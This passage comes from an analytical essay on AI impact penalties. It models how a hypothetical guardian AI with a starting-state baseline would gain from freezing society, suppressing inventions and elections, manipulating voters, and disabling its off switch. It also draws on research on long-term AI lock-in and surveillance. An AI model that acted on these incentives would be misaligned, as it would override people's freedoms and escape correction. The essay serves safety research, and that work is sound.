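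The experiments on starting-state baselines date from 2019 and 2020 and used gridworlds. Nobody seems to have published a later test, either in a larger simulated world or on a language-model agent. Recent researchers have mostly used other comparisons. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, measured an AI's side effects against stepwise inaction in a gridworld where it has to smash a vat to rescue someone trapped inside. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, penalized language-model agents for departing from a cautious default action at each step. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents 201 office-style tasks and checks whether the user had authorized each change an agent made, while *Small agents should know what their tools do* relies on declarations of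 what each tool may change. In both, a colleague's new calendar entry would not count against the agent, because the agent did not make it.

### Six changes under a guardian

Nobody has tested any of these measures on a society, so we can only reason from their formulas. Suppose the designers of the guardian switched on in 2040 to prevent engineered pandemics describe the world at a human scale: who is alive and how old they are, what people own and know, which languages they speak, and who holds office. The guardian could then have a reason to oppose the following changes.

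| Change since 2040 | Plain distance | Unreachability | Relative reachability, truncated | Attainable utility, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone eats a meal | Yes | Hardly, if the guardian can replace the meal | Hardly, for the same reason | Hardly, for the same reason |
| Someone dies | Yes | Yes, if nothing irreversible has happened before | Yes | Yes, if a goal involves that person |
| A child grows up | Yes | Yes, if nothing irreversible has happened before | Yes | Yes, if a goal depends on the child's age |
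| Someone makes an invention | Yes | Only if the guardian cannot undo it | Only for what it puts out of reach | Yes, including for new abilities |
| A language dies out | Yes | Not if the guardian could revive it | Not if the guardian could revive it | Only if a goal involves the language |
| Voters change the government | Yes | Not if the guardian could reverse it | Not if the guardian could reverse it | Only if it alters what the guardian can achieve |

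Plain distance penalizes every change on the list. It also gives the guardian a reason to undo changes it failed to prevent, because each restored feature reduces the penalty. The guardian could lower its penalty by keeping the ministers of 2040 in office and by destroying new machines along with the plans for them. In SafeLife the AI attacked the spawners instead of chasing every yellow cell, and a guardian might likewise close a research institute instead of suppressing its inventions one at a time. Unless the designers give important features more weight, a haircut could add as much to the penalty as a death.

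If the penalty measured unreachability, it would probably stop no ordinary change. The guardian would have a strong reason to prevent the first irreversible change, but people die every minute and everyone grows older, so the world of 2040 would become unreachable almost at once, as the starting state did in the sushi restaurant. The penalty would then stay at its maximum. It would give the guardian no reason to oppose an election, but also no reason to avoid killing a million people, since their deaths would not increase the penalty.

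Truncated relative reachability would let people do almost anything the guardian could reverse. If the last speaker of a language dies and nobody has recorded it, every state in which people speak that language becomes unreachable. But if the guardian has recordings and a grammar, it could teach the language to others, so reachability would hardly fall. The penalty would therefore give the guardian a reason to make those recordings before the speaker dies, which most linguists would welcome. The same reasoning favours seed banks and archives.

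A girl who is eight in 2040 is eighteen in 2050, and the guardian cannot make her eight again. A reachability measure counts this as a loss, although most people would call growing up a gain because she can now do far more than before. In 2040 the guardian could already reach the states in which she is eighteen by waiting, so growing up adds no reachable states and removes those in which she is a child. The guardian would reduce its penalty if it found a way to stop her from ageing.

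An invention can also count as a loss if the designers' description of the world includes what people know. Once someone has had the idea, the guardian can't return to a world in which nobody has, unless it can make people forget it. If the description covers only machines, the guardian has no reason to object, because it could scrap every copy and return to a world without them. The more thoroughly the designers describe human life, the more changes of this kind count as losses.

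However, the vase calculation also applies to deaths. If deaths are independent, irreversible losses and every state has equal weight, the first death removes half of the reachable states and the tenth adds about a thousandth to the penalty. A guardian that could not prevent the earliest deaths would soon have little reason to prevent later ones, or to avoid causing them. Designers could avoid this problem by choosing different weights or by measuring reachability over a sample of representative states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that calculating the reachability of every state is impractical in anything more complex than a gridworld, so designers would need some such shortcut anyway. How the guardian treated a dying language would then depend on whether any state in the sample included it.

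Under absolute attainable utility, the guardian would also oppose progress. Suppose a chemist invents a cheap battery that makes it easier for the guardian to achieve most of the goals in its set. Each increase in V_g adds to the penalty, so the guardian has a reason to stop the battery even though nobody is worse off. The penalty is largest for surprises and for inventions that would otherwise have been decades away. If the guardian could have expected the battery within a year, V_g in 2040 already included most of the battery's value, so the penalty would be small. Under this measure, a society could change its customs and rulers fairly freely, as long as the guardian's abilities stayed much the same.

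V_g measures what the guardian can achieve, which may have little to do with what citizens can achieve. If a new government abolishes a free press but the guardian can pursue its goals as well as before, attainable utility does not change. If another government takes away half of the guardian's robots, both the truncated and the absolute versions count that as a loss, so the guardian has a reason to keep that government out of office. If a third government doubles the number of robots, only the absolute version gives the guardian a reason to object. Designers could include goals that depend on a free press, but they would then have to list what matters to people, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

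### What a stronger guardian would tolerate

Reachability depends on the AI's own best policy, so the same event can incur a large penalty for a weak AI and almost none for a strong one. If the household robot cannot bake, an eaten loaf has an unreachability of 1. If it can bake an identical loaf in twenty steps and γᵣ is 0.99, the unreachability is about 0.18, so the robot has much less reason to stop the children from eating the loaf at breakfast.

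A more capable guardian could tolerate more changes in the same way. It might let a species disappear from the wild because it could breed the animals again from stored cells, or let a city rebuild its old quarter because it had complete plans of every house. Deaths and ageing would be among the last changes it tolerated, because they would be among the last to become reversible.

This tolerance depends on what the guardian could do by any means, including those nobody would permit, because R contains no term for consent. If the guardian could reinstate the ministers of 2040 by force, their government remains reachable and an election incurs little penalty. If it could not, the election counts as a loss, and the guardian has a reason to prevent it. The voters are safer from interference in the first case only because the guardian is better able to overrule them. They would also have trouble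 reducing that ability later, because many changes the guardian had tolerated would become irreversible once it lost the power to undo them.

An absolute measure also penalizes the guardian for becoming more capable than it was in 2040. Plain distance penalizes changes to the world until somebody reverses them, however capable the guardian is, and a stronger guardian could reverse more of them.

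## How power and a long term of office lead from interference to a frozen society

A guardian AI that can undo many changes can usually prevent them too, and prevention takes less effort. Suppose an AI's deviation measure includes what people in its town wear and whom they marry. A household robot can't stop these things from changing, so its penalty grows while it continues its chores. A guardian with the same penalty can reduce it by controlling people.

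### Stopping change at its source

Suppose that in 2043 a team of twelve chemists is close to inventing a cheap battery, which would reach ten million homes by 2053. In 2043, the guardian could prevent the invention by delaying a single delivery of laboratory equipment. To undo it in 2053, the guardian would have to collect ten million batteries, reopen the power stations that had lost their customers, and find a way to stop everyone who knew how to make the batteries from making more.

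Other changes also become harder to undo as they spread. The guardian can stop a family from emigrating by cancelling its tickets. Twenty years after the family leaves, it has a business, neighbours and grandchildren abroad, and sending everyone back would disrupt two countries without restoring either to its condition in 2040. Similarly, a guardian that controls the doors and the network can stop five people from founding a political party by denying them a room and a mailing list, but it would need something closer to an army to stop the party once it had two million members.

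The guardian also keeps more reward by preventing changes early. It loses reward for a lasting change in every year after the change happens, so over the 200-year term that Goertzel imagined, a change in the first year would reduce its reward about 199 times, while one in the last year would hardly reduce it at all. The guardian therefore has the strongest reason to be strict when it has just started work, before people have had much chance to see how it behaves.

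Nobody can tell in advance which research will succeed, but the guardian doesn't need to know. If a change has only a probability p of happening, the earlier cost comparison becomes

C < pβΔ / (1 − γ)

where C is the task reward that prevention costs and Δ is the deviation that the change would add at every step. Suppose a line of research has a 1 per cent chance of producing an invention that would add 1,000 units of deviation a year from then on. With β at 1 and γ at 0.99 for each year, the guardian would give up as many as 1,000 points of task reward to close it down. Ninety-nine such projects in a hundred would have led to nothing. If they began after 2040, stopping them adds no deviation, because the world of 2040 did not contain them either.

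The guardian could intervene even earlier, by shaping what people want. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay on how present events could shape the very long run, considers a dictator who can choose the preferences of the next generation. Such a dictator would not need to watch people, because nobody would want to rebel. A guardian could likewise raise children to prefer the world of 2040. The deviation measure would count this as a change if it included people's preferences, but if it covered only what people did and owned, this method might incur the smallest penalty.

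### The machinery of suppression is a change too

An obvious objection is that the guardian might do better to leave people alone. Its cameras, checkpoints and robots would themselves be a worldwide departure from the starting state, just as the barricade across the kitchen door was a departure on a smaller scale.

Whether it would do better depends on how long it expects to work. The following model is illustrative: its figures are invented, and nobody has measured either of the quantities in it. Suppose ordinary change adds δ units of deviation a year. After one year the deviation is δ, after two years it is 2δ, and after t years it is δt. The machinery of suppression adds P units in every year that it stands, and it stops the drift completely. If the guardian works for T years, its total losses are:

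- Leaving society alone: β · δT²/2
- Suppressing change: β · PT

Suppression therefore loses less reward when

δT/2 > P

The left side is the average deviation over the term if people go on changing things. That deviation starts at zero and grows each year, while the deviation from the machinery stays the same. If P is 10δ, the machinery makes the world as different from 2040 as ten years of ordinary change would, and the guardian does better to suppress change in any term longer than 20 years.

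| Length of term | Total deviation if society changes | Total deviation under suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 50δ | 100δ |
| 20 years | 200δ | 200δ |
| 50 years | 1,250δ | 500δ |
| 200 years | 20,000δ | 2,000δ |

The objection is correct for a guardian with a ten-year term, which would lose twice as much by suppressing change as by tolerating it. But a guardian with a 200-year term would lose ten times as much by tolerating change as by suppressing it.

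The penalty weight β multiplies both totals, so it cancels, and changing it does not move the threshold. This undermines a natural and, in principle, safe way of choosing β that Naiff and Goel described. The designer starts with a weight so high that the AI does essentially nothing, then lowers it until the AI completes its task. Naiff and Goel worried that the AI might pass abruptly from useless to harmful. Under a starting-state baseline, the procedure can go wrong before anyone lowers the weight. A guardian with a long term and a very high β would intervene, because doing nothing would let the deviation grow.

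The cancellation is exact only if suppression doesn't reduce task reward. Suppose the guardian loses C points of task reward over its term because its robots are busy suppressing change. Suppression then raises its total score when δT²/2 − PT exceeds C/β. If C/β is 400δ and P is still 10δ, the threshold is 40 years. Halving β raises it to about 51 years. A lower weight can therefore postpone the freeze, but the avoided penalty grows with the square of T and eventually exceeds any fixed C. The lower weight also makes the guardian less careful about everything else.

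### Changing the assumptions

The 20-year threshold assumes that the guardian keeps the machinery for its whole term. If it can remove the machinery without trace, the threshold falls to ten years. Suppressing a year's change prevents a deviation of δ in each remaining year, and the guardian should do so whenever the total exceeds P, which happens when more than ten years remain. A guardian with a 200-year term would therefore suppress change for the first 190 years and allow it for the last ten.

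Much also depends on when the guardian is penalized. Naiff and Goel discuss a penalty by Charlie Griffin and colleagues that counts, at each step, only the latest change in distance from the baseline. The total therefore depends only on the final state. The penalty in SafeLife, which was cancelled when the AI restored a cell, works in much the same way. With such a penalty, the guardian's total is βδT if it leaves society alone and βP if it suppresses change and the machinery is still standing at the end, so the threshold is again ten years. If the guardian dismantles the machinery just before the end, suppression incurs no penalty and is the better choice for it over a term of any length.

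Some features of society, such as hemlines and the popularity of governments, rise and fall instead of moving steadily in one direction. Suppose such a feature wanders at random, and σ is the standard deviation of its yearly steps. Its expected distance from the start after t years is σ√(2t/π), which grows much more slowly than δt. The average of that distance over T years is about 0.53σ√T. If P is 10σ, suppression becomes worthwhile only after about 353 years, well beyond Goertzel's term. But the threshold varies with the square of P, so if P is 5σ it is only about 88 years. If science and fashion were equally difficult to suppress, the guardian would have a reason to stop science, which builds on itself, long before it had a reason to stop fashion.

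Discounting can remove the incentive altogether. If the guardian works indefinitely and values each year's reward at γ times the previous year's, suppression pays when

δγ / (1 − γ) > P

With P at 10δ, a guardian freezes society if γ is 0.99, because the left side is 99δ, and leaves it alone if γ is 0.9, because the left side is 9δ. The yearly rate is the one that matters. A guardian that acts once a day with a daily γ of 0.99 has a yearly γ of less than 0.03, so it would not build anything to stop slow change, but it would also give very little weight to a pandemic next year. Even with a yearly γ of 0.9, a pandemic 20 years away counts for only 12 per cent of one today. Designers who want the guardian to prevent distant catastrophes therefore need to give it a high yearly γ, which also makes a freeze worthwhile to it.

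A fixed term offers similar protection, provided the guardian believes its appointment will end on schedule. If it expects its operators to keep renewing a ten-year appointment, and its losses carry over from one appointment to the next, then T in the model is the whole period it expects to serve.

Some deviation measures have a ceiling. If it is below P, suppression is never worthwhile, because building the machinery raises the deviation to the ceiling immediately, while ordinary change takes years to do so. If the ceiling is 8δ, ordinary change reaches it after eight years, and the penalty then stops restraining large acts, as it does with unreachability. A ceiling slightly above P only delays suppression. At 11δ, the threshold is about 60 years.

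The model's most generous assumption is that suppression works perfectly at a constant cost. Studies of authoritarian governments give reasons to doubt both parts. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI improves a regime's surveillance, but the regime still depends on people to do the coercing, and they can shirk or defect. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a problem that would remain even if every enforcer obeyed. Any system that predicts threats needs a threshold for acting. If the threshold is low, the regime punishes harmless people and provokes a backlash, and if it is high, the regime misses real threats. The article finds cycles of tightening and abrupt loosening in China.

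A guardian with its own robots would largely avoid Lian's problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that regimes can secure permanent loyalty much more easily from AI supporters than from human ones. The prediction problem is harder to avoid, because even a very capable guardian would sometimes mistake a harmless meeting for the start of a movement. Backlash is also a departure from the starting state, so P might rise over time. If P rises by half of δ each year, the threshold doubles to 40 years. If P rises as fast as ordinary change would have, suppression never becomes the lower-impact choice.

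| Assumption, with P starting at 10δ except where stated | Suppression pays in a term beyond |
|---|---|
| Basic model | 20 years |
| The guardian can dismantle the machinery early | 10 years |
| Ordinary change speeds up by 5 per cent a year | About 15 years |
| Suppression stops only half of ordinary change | 40 years |
| P rises by half of δ each year | 40 years |
| P rises by δ each year | No term |
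| Change wanders at random and P is 10σ | About 353 years |
| The deviation measure has a ceiling of 11δ | About 60 years |
| The deviation measure has a ceiling below P | No term |

The model also treats society as one thing, which the guardian either freezes or leaves alone. In practice the guardian could make the comparison separately for each kind of change. If a city already requires permits for new buildings, blocking them might cause little deviation, say twice what a year of building adds, and the threshold would be four years. Stopping people from inventing slang might cause a hundred times the deviation that a year of new slang adds, and the threshold would be 200 years. The longer the guardian expects to work, the more kinds of change it has reason to stop.

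### Holding matter still

The freeze could extend beyond society. If the designers describe the world by the position of every atom, each breeze and heartbeat adds deviation, and the penalty is lowest when nothing moves. A sufficiently powerful AI would then have a reason to freeze all matter in place.

No known technology could do this. The result also depends on how the world is described, because a description that included each atom's speed would count sudden stillness as an enormous change. The thought experiment is useful mainly as a warning about testing. A weak AI with this penalty would appear cautious, since it could reduce the penalty only by moving fewer things itself. Its operators would have no occasion to learn which state of the world minimized the penalty until they had built an AI able to approach that state.

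A purely physical measure also gives human affairs very little weight. Naiff and Goel retell Stuart Armstrong's example of an AI that calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that the planets will leave their expected orbits within a billion years. On this measure, the death of every human being is trivial compared with that much displaced mass. A guardian using it would have more reason to stop the tides than to stop an election. Designers would presumably avoid this by describing the world at a human scale.

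### Whether a guardian could keep it up

Past rulers who wanted their arrangements to last forever have failed, often quickly. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) give the most detailed argument that AI could change this. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that a dominant institution with AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years, though they do not claim that this is likely.

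Their argument starts with why states have been unstable. Foreign armies invade, leaders grow old and die, new technologies favour new values, and soldiers join rebellions. A world government would have no foreign enemies. AI systems do not age, and an institution that relied on them for its army and power supply could survive even if every human refused to cooperate. It could copy its goals without error, much as computers already correct errors in stored data, and keep the copies in so many places that only a worldwide disaster would destroy them all.

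Finnveden and colleagues were less certain that the AI systems would keep following those goals. An AI has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might change its goals. An institution could guard against this by restarting an untouched copy of the original AI for every important decision, or by having many copies with different experiences vote. If even that seemed too risky, the institution could halt technological progress and all other social change, so that its AIs never faced a situation the original goals did not cover. Finnveden and colleagues were especially confident about stability on Earth for millions of years because it would be compatible with "complete stagnation".

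Most institutions would sacrifice a lot by stagnating, but a guardian with a starting-state baseline already has a reason to want stagnation. It would therefore be aiming for the kind of stability that Finnveden and colleagues consider easiest to achieve. The freeze would also be self-reinforcing, because each change the guardian prevented would be one fewer that might disturb its goals.

They also thought surveillance would be affordable. In 2022, eight of the leading AI chips cost about $10 an hour to rent, and together they probably matched or exceeded the computing power of a human brain. Finnveden and colleagues expected prices to fall and AI systems to far outnumber people. Assigning one AI to watch each person would then take only a small fraction of the world's productive capacity. This is relevant to P, but P measures deviation from the world of 2040, and ten billion cheap watchers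 could still be a large deviation. P would be smaller if the watchers ran on phones and cameras that people already owned.

However, an institution that only wants to stay in power has to control much less than a guardian trying to freeze society. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that it might need to control only weapons of mass destruction, rival military power, unauthorized departures into space and possibly the spread of some ideas. It could still let people vote. They also thought it might be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. A guardian with a starting-state baseline would also have to deal with births, friendships, songs and discoveries, which no government has ever had much control over. The argument therefore makes it plausible that a guardian could stay in power for a very long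 time, but leaves it much less clear that it could hold a whole society still.

The guardian also wouldn't need all the means of long-term control from the start. Finnveden and colleagues pointed out that an institution could first invest in stability for a few decades, then use that time to prepare for the next few hundred years. Much of the work needs doing only once, so each extension might take fewer resources than the last. Forethought gives the example of a world government that secures itself for 10 years, then uses those years to secure another 20, and then another 40. A guardian could extend its control in the same way, beginning with changes that are easy to stop.

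*Liberalism Forever* (2026), a reply to this literature, argues that humanity should manage the far future by adapting existing liberal institutions to new challenges rather than by inventing radically new ones. A guardian that kept courts and parliaments as they were in 2040 would preserve those institutions but also prevent them from adapting.

### Pressure from the task

A guardian might also stop change because of its task, even without an impact penalty. If it earns reward only for days without an engineered pandemic, it would close a thousand laboratories to remove a slight risk. Wars and new technologies similarly threaten its reward, so it would have reason to prevent them too.

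The two pressures overlap, but they apply to different changes:

| Change since 2040 | Pressure from the baseline | Pressure from preventing engineered pandemics |
|---|---|---|
| Musicians invent a new style | Against | None |
| Children grow up | Against | None |
| A firm sells cheap machines for making DNA | Against | Against |
| Two countries go to war | Against | Against, if war makes biological weapons more likely |
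| Doctors develop a vaccine against most viruses | Against | In favour |
| A government closes a risky laboratory that was open in 2040 | Against | In favour |

Task pressure is directed at risk, so it does not apply to music, and it weakens if people find a way to make engineered pandemics impossible. Baseline pressure applies to anything the deviation measure registers, including changes that make people safer, and it continues even when no danger is left.

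Designers add an impact penalty partly to resist task pressure, but a starting-state baseline protects only the laboratories that were open in 2040, because closing one of those is a deviation. Closing a laboratory that opened in 2045 brings the world nearer to the baseline, so the penalty rewards the guardian for an action it was meant to discourage. As old laboratories shut for ordinary reasons and new ones replace them, the penalty restrains the guardian less and less.

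The guardian's task can also require much of the machinery it would use to suppress ordinary change. Finnveden and colleagues noted that preventing worldwide destruction might require extensive surveillance, which any civilization wanting to avoid destruction would then need, whether or not it wanted to lock anything in. Suppose the guardian needs most of its cameras and robots to prevent pandemics, and these account for 8δ of the 10δ in the model. It will keep them whatever it does about ordinary change, so suppressing that change adds only 2δ, and the threshold falls from 20 years to four.

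Operators could find out which pressure explains a particular intervention by rerunning the guardian's decision in a simulation, once with β at zero and once with the task reward at zero. If it blocks the new music only when β is above zero, the baseline is the cause, and a different baseline might solve the problem. If it blocks the DNA machines in both runs, either pressure alone is enough, and the guardian would still block them under a different baseline.

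## Arguments for the starting-state baseline, and the objections to them

Of the three baselines, only the starting state makes a guardian AI lose reward when somebody else starts a pandemic. That looks like an advantage for a system whose only purpose is to prevent catastrophes.

### Catastrophes are changes too

The world of 1 January 2040 contains no engineered pandemic. If one breaks out in 2045, the deaths, full hospitals and empty streets are departures from the 2040 state. A starting-state penalty therefore gives the guardian a reason to prevent the outbreak, even if the designers forgot to put pandemics in the task reward.

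In the nearest thing to an experiment on this, Krakovna and colleagues gave an AI 50 points for taking a vase off a conveyor belt that would otherwise have carried it to destruction. With a starting-state baseline, the AI rescued the vase and left it safe under every deviation measure they tried, whereas some penalties with an inaction baseline led it to put the vase back on the belt. However, an AI with no penalty did almost as well, scoring 0.98 out of 1. The starting-state penalty didn't prevent the rescue, but the AI rescued the vase because of the 50 points.

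The trouble is that the property that makes the penalty sensitive to other people's catastrophes also makes it sensitive to everything else they do. The difficulty is general:

1. If a baseline filters out changes that the AI did not cause, it also filters out catastrophes that the AI did not cause.
2. If a baseline does not filter out those changes, it also counts ordinary change.
3. A deviation measure that is blind to value cannot tell a catastrophe from ordinary change of a similar size.

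So with such a measure, a penalty that gives the guardian a reason to prevent other people's catastrophes also gives it a reason to prevent their ordinary changes.

A reader of *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting online as Vika, 2020) asked whether an impact measure should treat the default outcome differently if that outcome is terrible, such as a pedestrian's death. Krakovna replied that the baseline's role is to filter out whatever the AI did not cause.

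The claim about value-blind measures is easier to dispute, because catastrophes tend to be large. In the discussion below the post, Stuart Armstrong argued that the AI needs some grasp of what things mean to tell that a pedestrian going from alive to dead is bad but a pigeon going from the road into the air is fine. Krakovna answered that the size of the effect is enough in that case, because hitting the pedestrian removes more options than startling the pigeon, so relative reachability and attainable utility both penalize it more. But she agreed that impact measures probably need some grasp of meaning.

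Across a whole society, the size of a change is a poor guide to how harmful it is. Around 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so by 2045 about 300 million will have died since the guardian started work. A pandemic that killed 20 million would add only a fifteenth to that total. Designers could measure the speed of change instead, but a fast vaccination campaign would then look worse than a catastrophe that took fifty years.

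Lindner and colleagues showed the same failure to tell good effects from bad ones in an imaginary chemical plant, where an AI loses reward for the mass of waste it releases. The AI might choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger mass of oxygen. The penalty would also discourage it from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so. They suggested building values into the deviation measure, which would avoid the dilemma, but designers can get those values wrong just as they can get the task reward wrong.

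A guardian's task reward already gives it a motive to prevent catastrophes, so the penalty doesn't have to supply one. The designers could more simply choose a baseline that filters out what other people do and use the penalty only to restrain the guardian's own methods. In her post, Krakovna defends a similar division of labour, in which the task reward covers what the AI should do and the penalty covers what it should not.

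Lindner and colleagues had three objections to relying on the task reward in this way. A reward large enough to make an AI preserve the result of its task may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects. Many tasks have no finished state to reward. And an ongoing reward gives the AI a reason to avoid shutdown. The objections about side effects and shutdown apply to a guardian that earns reward for every day without a pandemic. But they apply under a starting-state baseline too, since nobody would build a guardian without a task reward.

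The designers do lose protection against catastrophes they failed to name. A guardian with a reward for preventing engineered pandemics and a baseline that filters out other people's actions has no reason to prevent a nuclear war, unless the war would make a pandemic more likely. This is a real drawback, and it's the same problem other lists have, that designers will leave things out. Still, a list of catastrophes is far shorter than a list of all the harmless things people might do in 200 years. And if the designers leave out nuclear war, the world is in roughly the position it would have been in without a guardian, whereas a starting-state baseline adds a harm by pushing the guardian to stop ordinary change. Rewarding the guardian for preventing named catastrophes therefore seems to me to work well enough that preventing catastrophes is a weak reason to choose a starting-state baseline.

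### A world already arranged for people

Another argument is based on the idea that people have spent a long time making the world suit them. Turner and colleagues pointed out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about this. With a starting-state baseline, the assumption is that the present state is well arranged. With an inaction baseline, it is that the processes already under way are well arranged, and with a stepwise inaction baseline, it is that people and other processes keep rearranging the world in response to the AI.

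*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned the first assumption into a method for learning what people want. A robot enters a room where Alice has been living and sees an intact vase in the middle. Suppose that half the convenient routes across the room would break the vase and that Alice has crossed five times. The vase would almost certainly have survived if she cared about it, but would have had a 1 in 32 chance if she didn't and picked routes at random. The intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she cares, and the robot can learn this without being told.

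The method does this calculation for every feature of the room at once. The reward Alice is pursuing has the form θ · f(s), where f(s) lists the features of state s, such as the number of broken vases, and θ gives the weight she puts on each. The robot assumes that Alice usually, though not always, picks actions that serve her reward. It then looks for the θ that makes the observed state s₀ most probable:

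p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

The sum runs over every past sequence τ of states and actions that could have ended in s₀. To compute it, the robot needs to know how the world works, for instance that vases break when someone walks into them and don't mend themselves. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the task reward.

Shah and colleagues compared this method with a penalty for departing from the starting state's features, and with relative reachability measured against inaction. The table shows whether each method produced the behaviour they wanted.

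| Simulated environment | Starting-state penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the way to a door | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, as Alice had been doing | No | No | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train when the task reward calls for it | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
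| Put a battery in the train when the task reward omits it | No | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase that Alice never went near | Yes | Yes | No |

The train result matters most. The AI with the starting-state penalty broke the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is, while the AI that inferred Alice's preferences left it alone. The train would be somewhere on its loop whatever Alice wanted, so its position was not evidence of her preferences, and the second AI gave it no weight. The inference method failed only once, for a similar reason. Alice's route never went near the far vase, so finding it intact was not evidence that she wanted it intact, and the AI broke it. When the AI did not know where Alice had started, it considered routes that would have passed the vase, and it left the vase intact.

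Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to interfere in changing environments, because it uses the starting state as a baseline. The toy train counts against the simplest version of that prediction. But the train was already running while Alice was there. It is harder to handle a change that people are part-way through making, because the model treats s₀ as the last state of Alice's activity. If the robot arrives the day before she moves house, it finds her belongings in boxes and may conclude that she wants them kept there, which would give it a reason to stop her from unpacking.

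Shah and colleagues acknowledged something close to this when they wrote that the inferred reward will usually favour keeping the world similar to s₀, and so will conflict with a task reward that calls for change. The results also depend on how long the AI thinks Alice has been at work. If it assumes 100 steps when she has picked only two apples, it infers that she can't care much about apples. A guardian could make the same mistake about malaria, inferring that people don't care much about getting rid of it because they have had thousands of years to do so and it is still there in the starting state.

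People also depend on things they did not arrange. Shah and colleagues gave the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there, so the method would not learn that they want it. They thought this mattered little for household robots but might matter for more capable systems. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues later tried to extend the method beyond gridworlds.

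Even so, this uses the starting state much better than a penalty does. The AI treats the state as evidence about what people want, so it can discount differences that nobody cares about, whereas a penalty uses the state as the standard and counts those differences anyway. People have arranged the world to suit themselves, which is a reason to learn from the arrangement but very little reason to hold them to it.

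### No counterfactuals and no blame

A practical advantage of a starting-state penalty over inaction baselines is that the designers don't have to work out what would have happened without the AI. They record the world once and compare later states with the record. Wainwright and Eckersley used the penalty in SafeLife partly for this reason. Krakovna and colleagues, by contrast, gave their AI a perfect model of what would happen if it did nothing, and left the problem of doing without that model to future work.

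In a gridworld such a model is a few lines of code. For a guardian in 2050, it would have to simulate ten years in which the guardian never acted. Lindner and colleagues noted that many real environments are chaotic, so that a small disturbance now leads to a very different state later. Even if the guardian had done almost nothing, the weather in 2050 would differ from that in a world without it, and an inaction baseline could penalize it heavily for acting at all. The starting-state baseline does better here because the weather of 2050 will differ from that of 1 January 2040 whatever the guardian does, so the difference gives it no particular reason to stay inactive.

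The advantage is smaller than it looks, though. The guardian still needs a model of the world to choose its actions, because it has to predict how far each one will move the world from its state in 2040. The record of that state also can't be complete, and if a dispute arises in 2090 about what a village was like in 2040, nobody can go back and check.

With a starting-state baseline, the designer also doesn't have to decide which changes the AI is responsible for. Suppose a forest burns down. The AI may have lit the fire, persuaded someone to light it, annoyed someone who then lit it, or set off a long chain of events that nobody could have foreseen. A designer who wants to penalize the AI only for its own effects has to decide which of these count. A starting-state baseline penalizes the AI in all of these cases, and also if lightning started the fire.

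Alex Turner, who later developed attainable utility, described a tradeoff that explains why the starting-state baseline is both attractive and dangerous. He called an AI clingy if it avoids certain effects itself and also stops other people from having them. If designers try to prevent clinginess by exempting what people do, the AI can scapegoat, which means it avoids the penalty by getting people to make the changes for it.

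Turner worked out one way to exempt people's actions from the penalty. The designer simulates the AI's plan, then simulates the same plan with the AI stopping partway. In both simulations, people act as they would if they had seen the AI carry on. The AI loses reward only for effects that depend on its own remaining actions, so it loses none if a person freely decides to break a vase. But it also loses none for a decision it obtained by threatening the person. To close this loophole, the designer would need to separate threats and manipulation from ordinary influence, and Turner doubted that anyone could do so concisely without making difficult judgments about value.

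A starting-state baseline lies at the clingy end of this tradeoff. If the guardian wants to close a laboratory that was open in 2040, it can't avoid the penalty by persuading the city council to close it, because the closed laboratory counts as a deviation whoever closed it. The baseline therefore discourages the guardian from manipulating people into changing things, but not from manipulating them into keeping things as they are. The guardian would have reason to persuade the council to refuse permission for a new laboratory, or to convince voters that the ministers of 2040 deserve another term.

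### The off switch

If a guardian turned out to be clingy, its operators would want to switch it off. In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested how impact penalties affect whether an AI disables its off switch. The AI was heading for a goal, and the episode would end before it arrived unless it disabled the switch. With a starting-state baseline, the AI left the switch alone under every penalty. With the inaction baseline, it disabled the switch under the versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that counted only losses, but not under the versions that also counted gains.

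Krakovna and colleagues thought the starting-state penalties probably worked because disabling the switch is irreversible. The result is encouraging, but they had tuned β to get the best performance from each penalty. In this environment the AI cannot both respect the switch and reach the goal, and the designers' score is higher when it respects the switch. The tuning would therefore pick a β large enough to make the AI give up on its task, if they tried any value that large.

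Turner and colleagues used the same kind of environment and got a less favourable result. Their AI with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone only when the penalty weight, λ, was above 1. At such weights, their main version of the AI never ended an episode by reaching its goal, because the penalty for ending it exceeded the reward of 1. An AI that gains nothing from reaching its goal has little reason to stop the switch from interfering.

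In the discussion below Vika's post, Turner also considered comparing each outcome with the AI's current state. He liked the idea but thought it created "pretty heavy shutdown avoidance incentives". The AI can achieve a great deal while it is running and nothing once it is off, so shutdown is a huge deviation on a measure like attainable utility. The same reasoning applies to a starting-state baseline, because the guardian was running and capable when it started work.

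Both findings can be true, because they depend on whether the AI's losses stop when it does. Suppose that disabling the switch adds 0.3 to the deviation at each step, that shutdown adds 1, and that 20 steps remain. Leaving the task reward aside, the AI's losses are:

| | Disable the switch | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Losses stop at shutdown | 6β | 0 |
| Losses continue after shutdown | 6β | 20β |

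In Krakovna and colleagues' test, shutdown ended the episode, so no penalty could follow it. An AI that plans as though the state after shutdown counts would do better to disable the switch. Krakovna and colleagues warned that their findings about the inaction baseline did not apply to an environment where interruption leaves the AI stuck and the episode continues.

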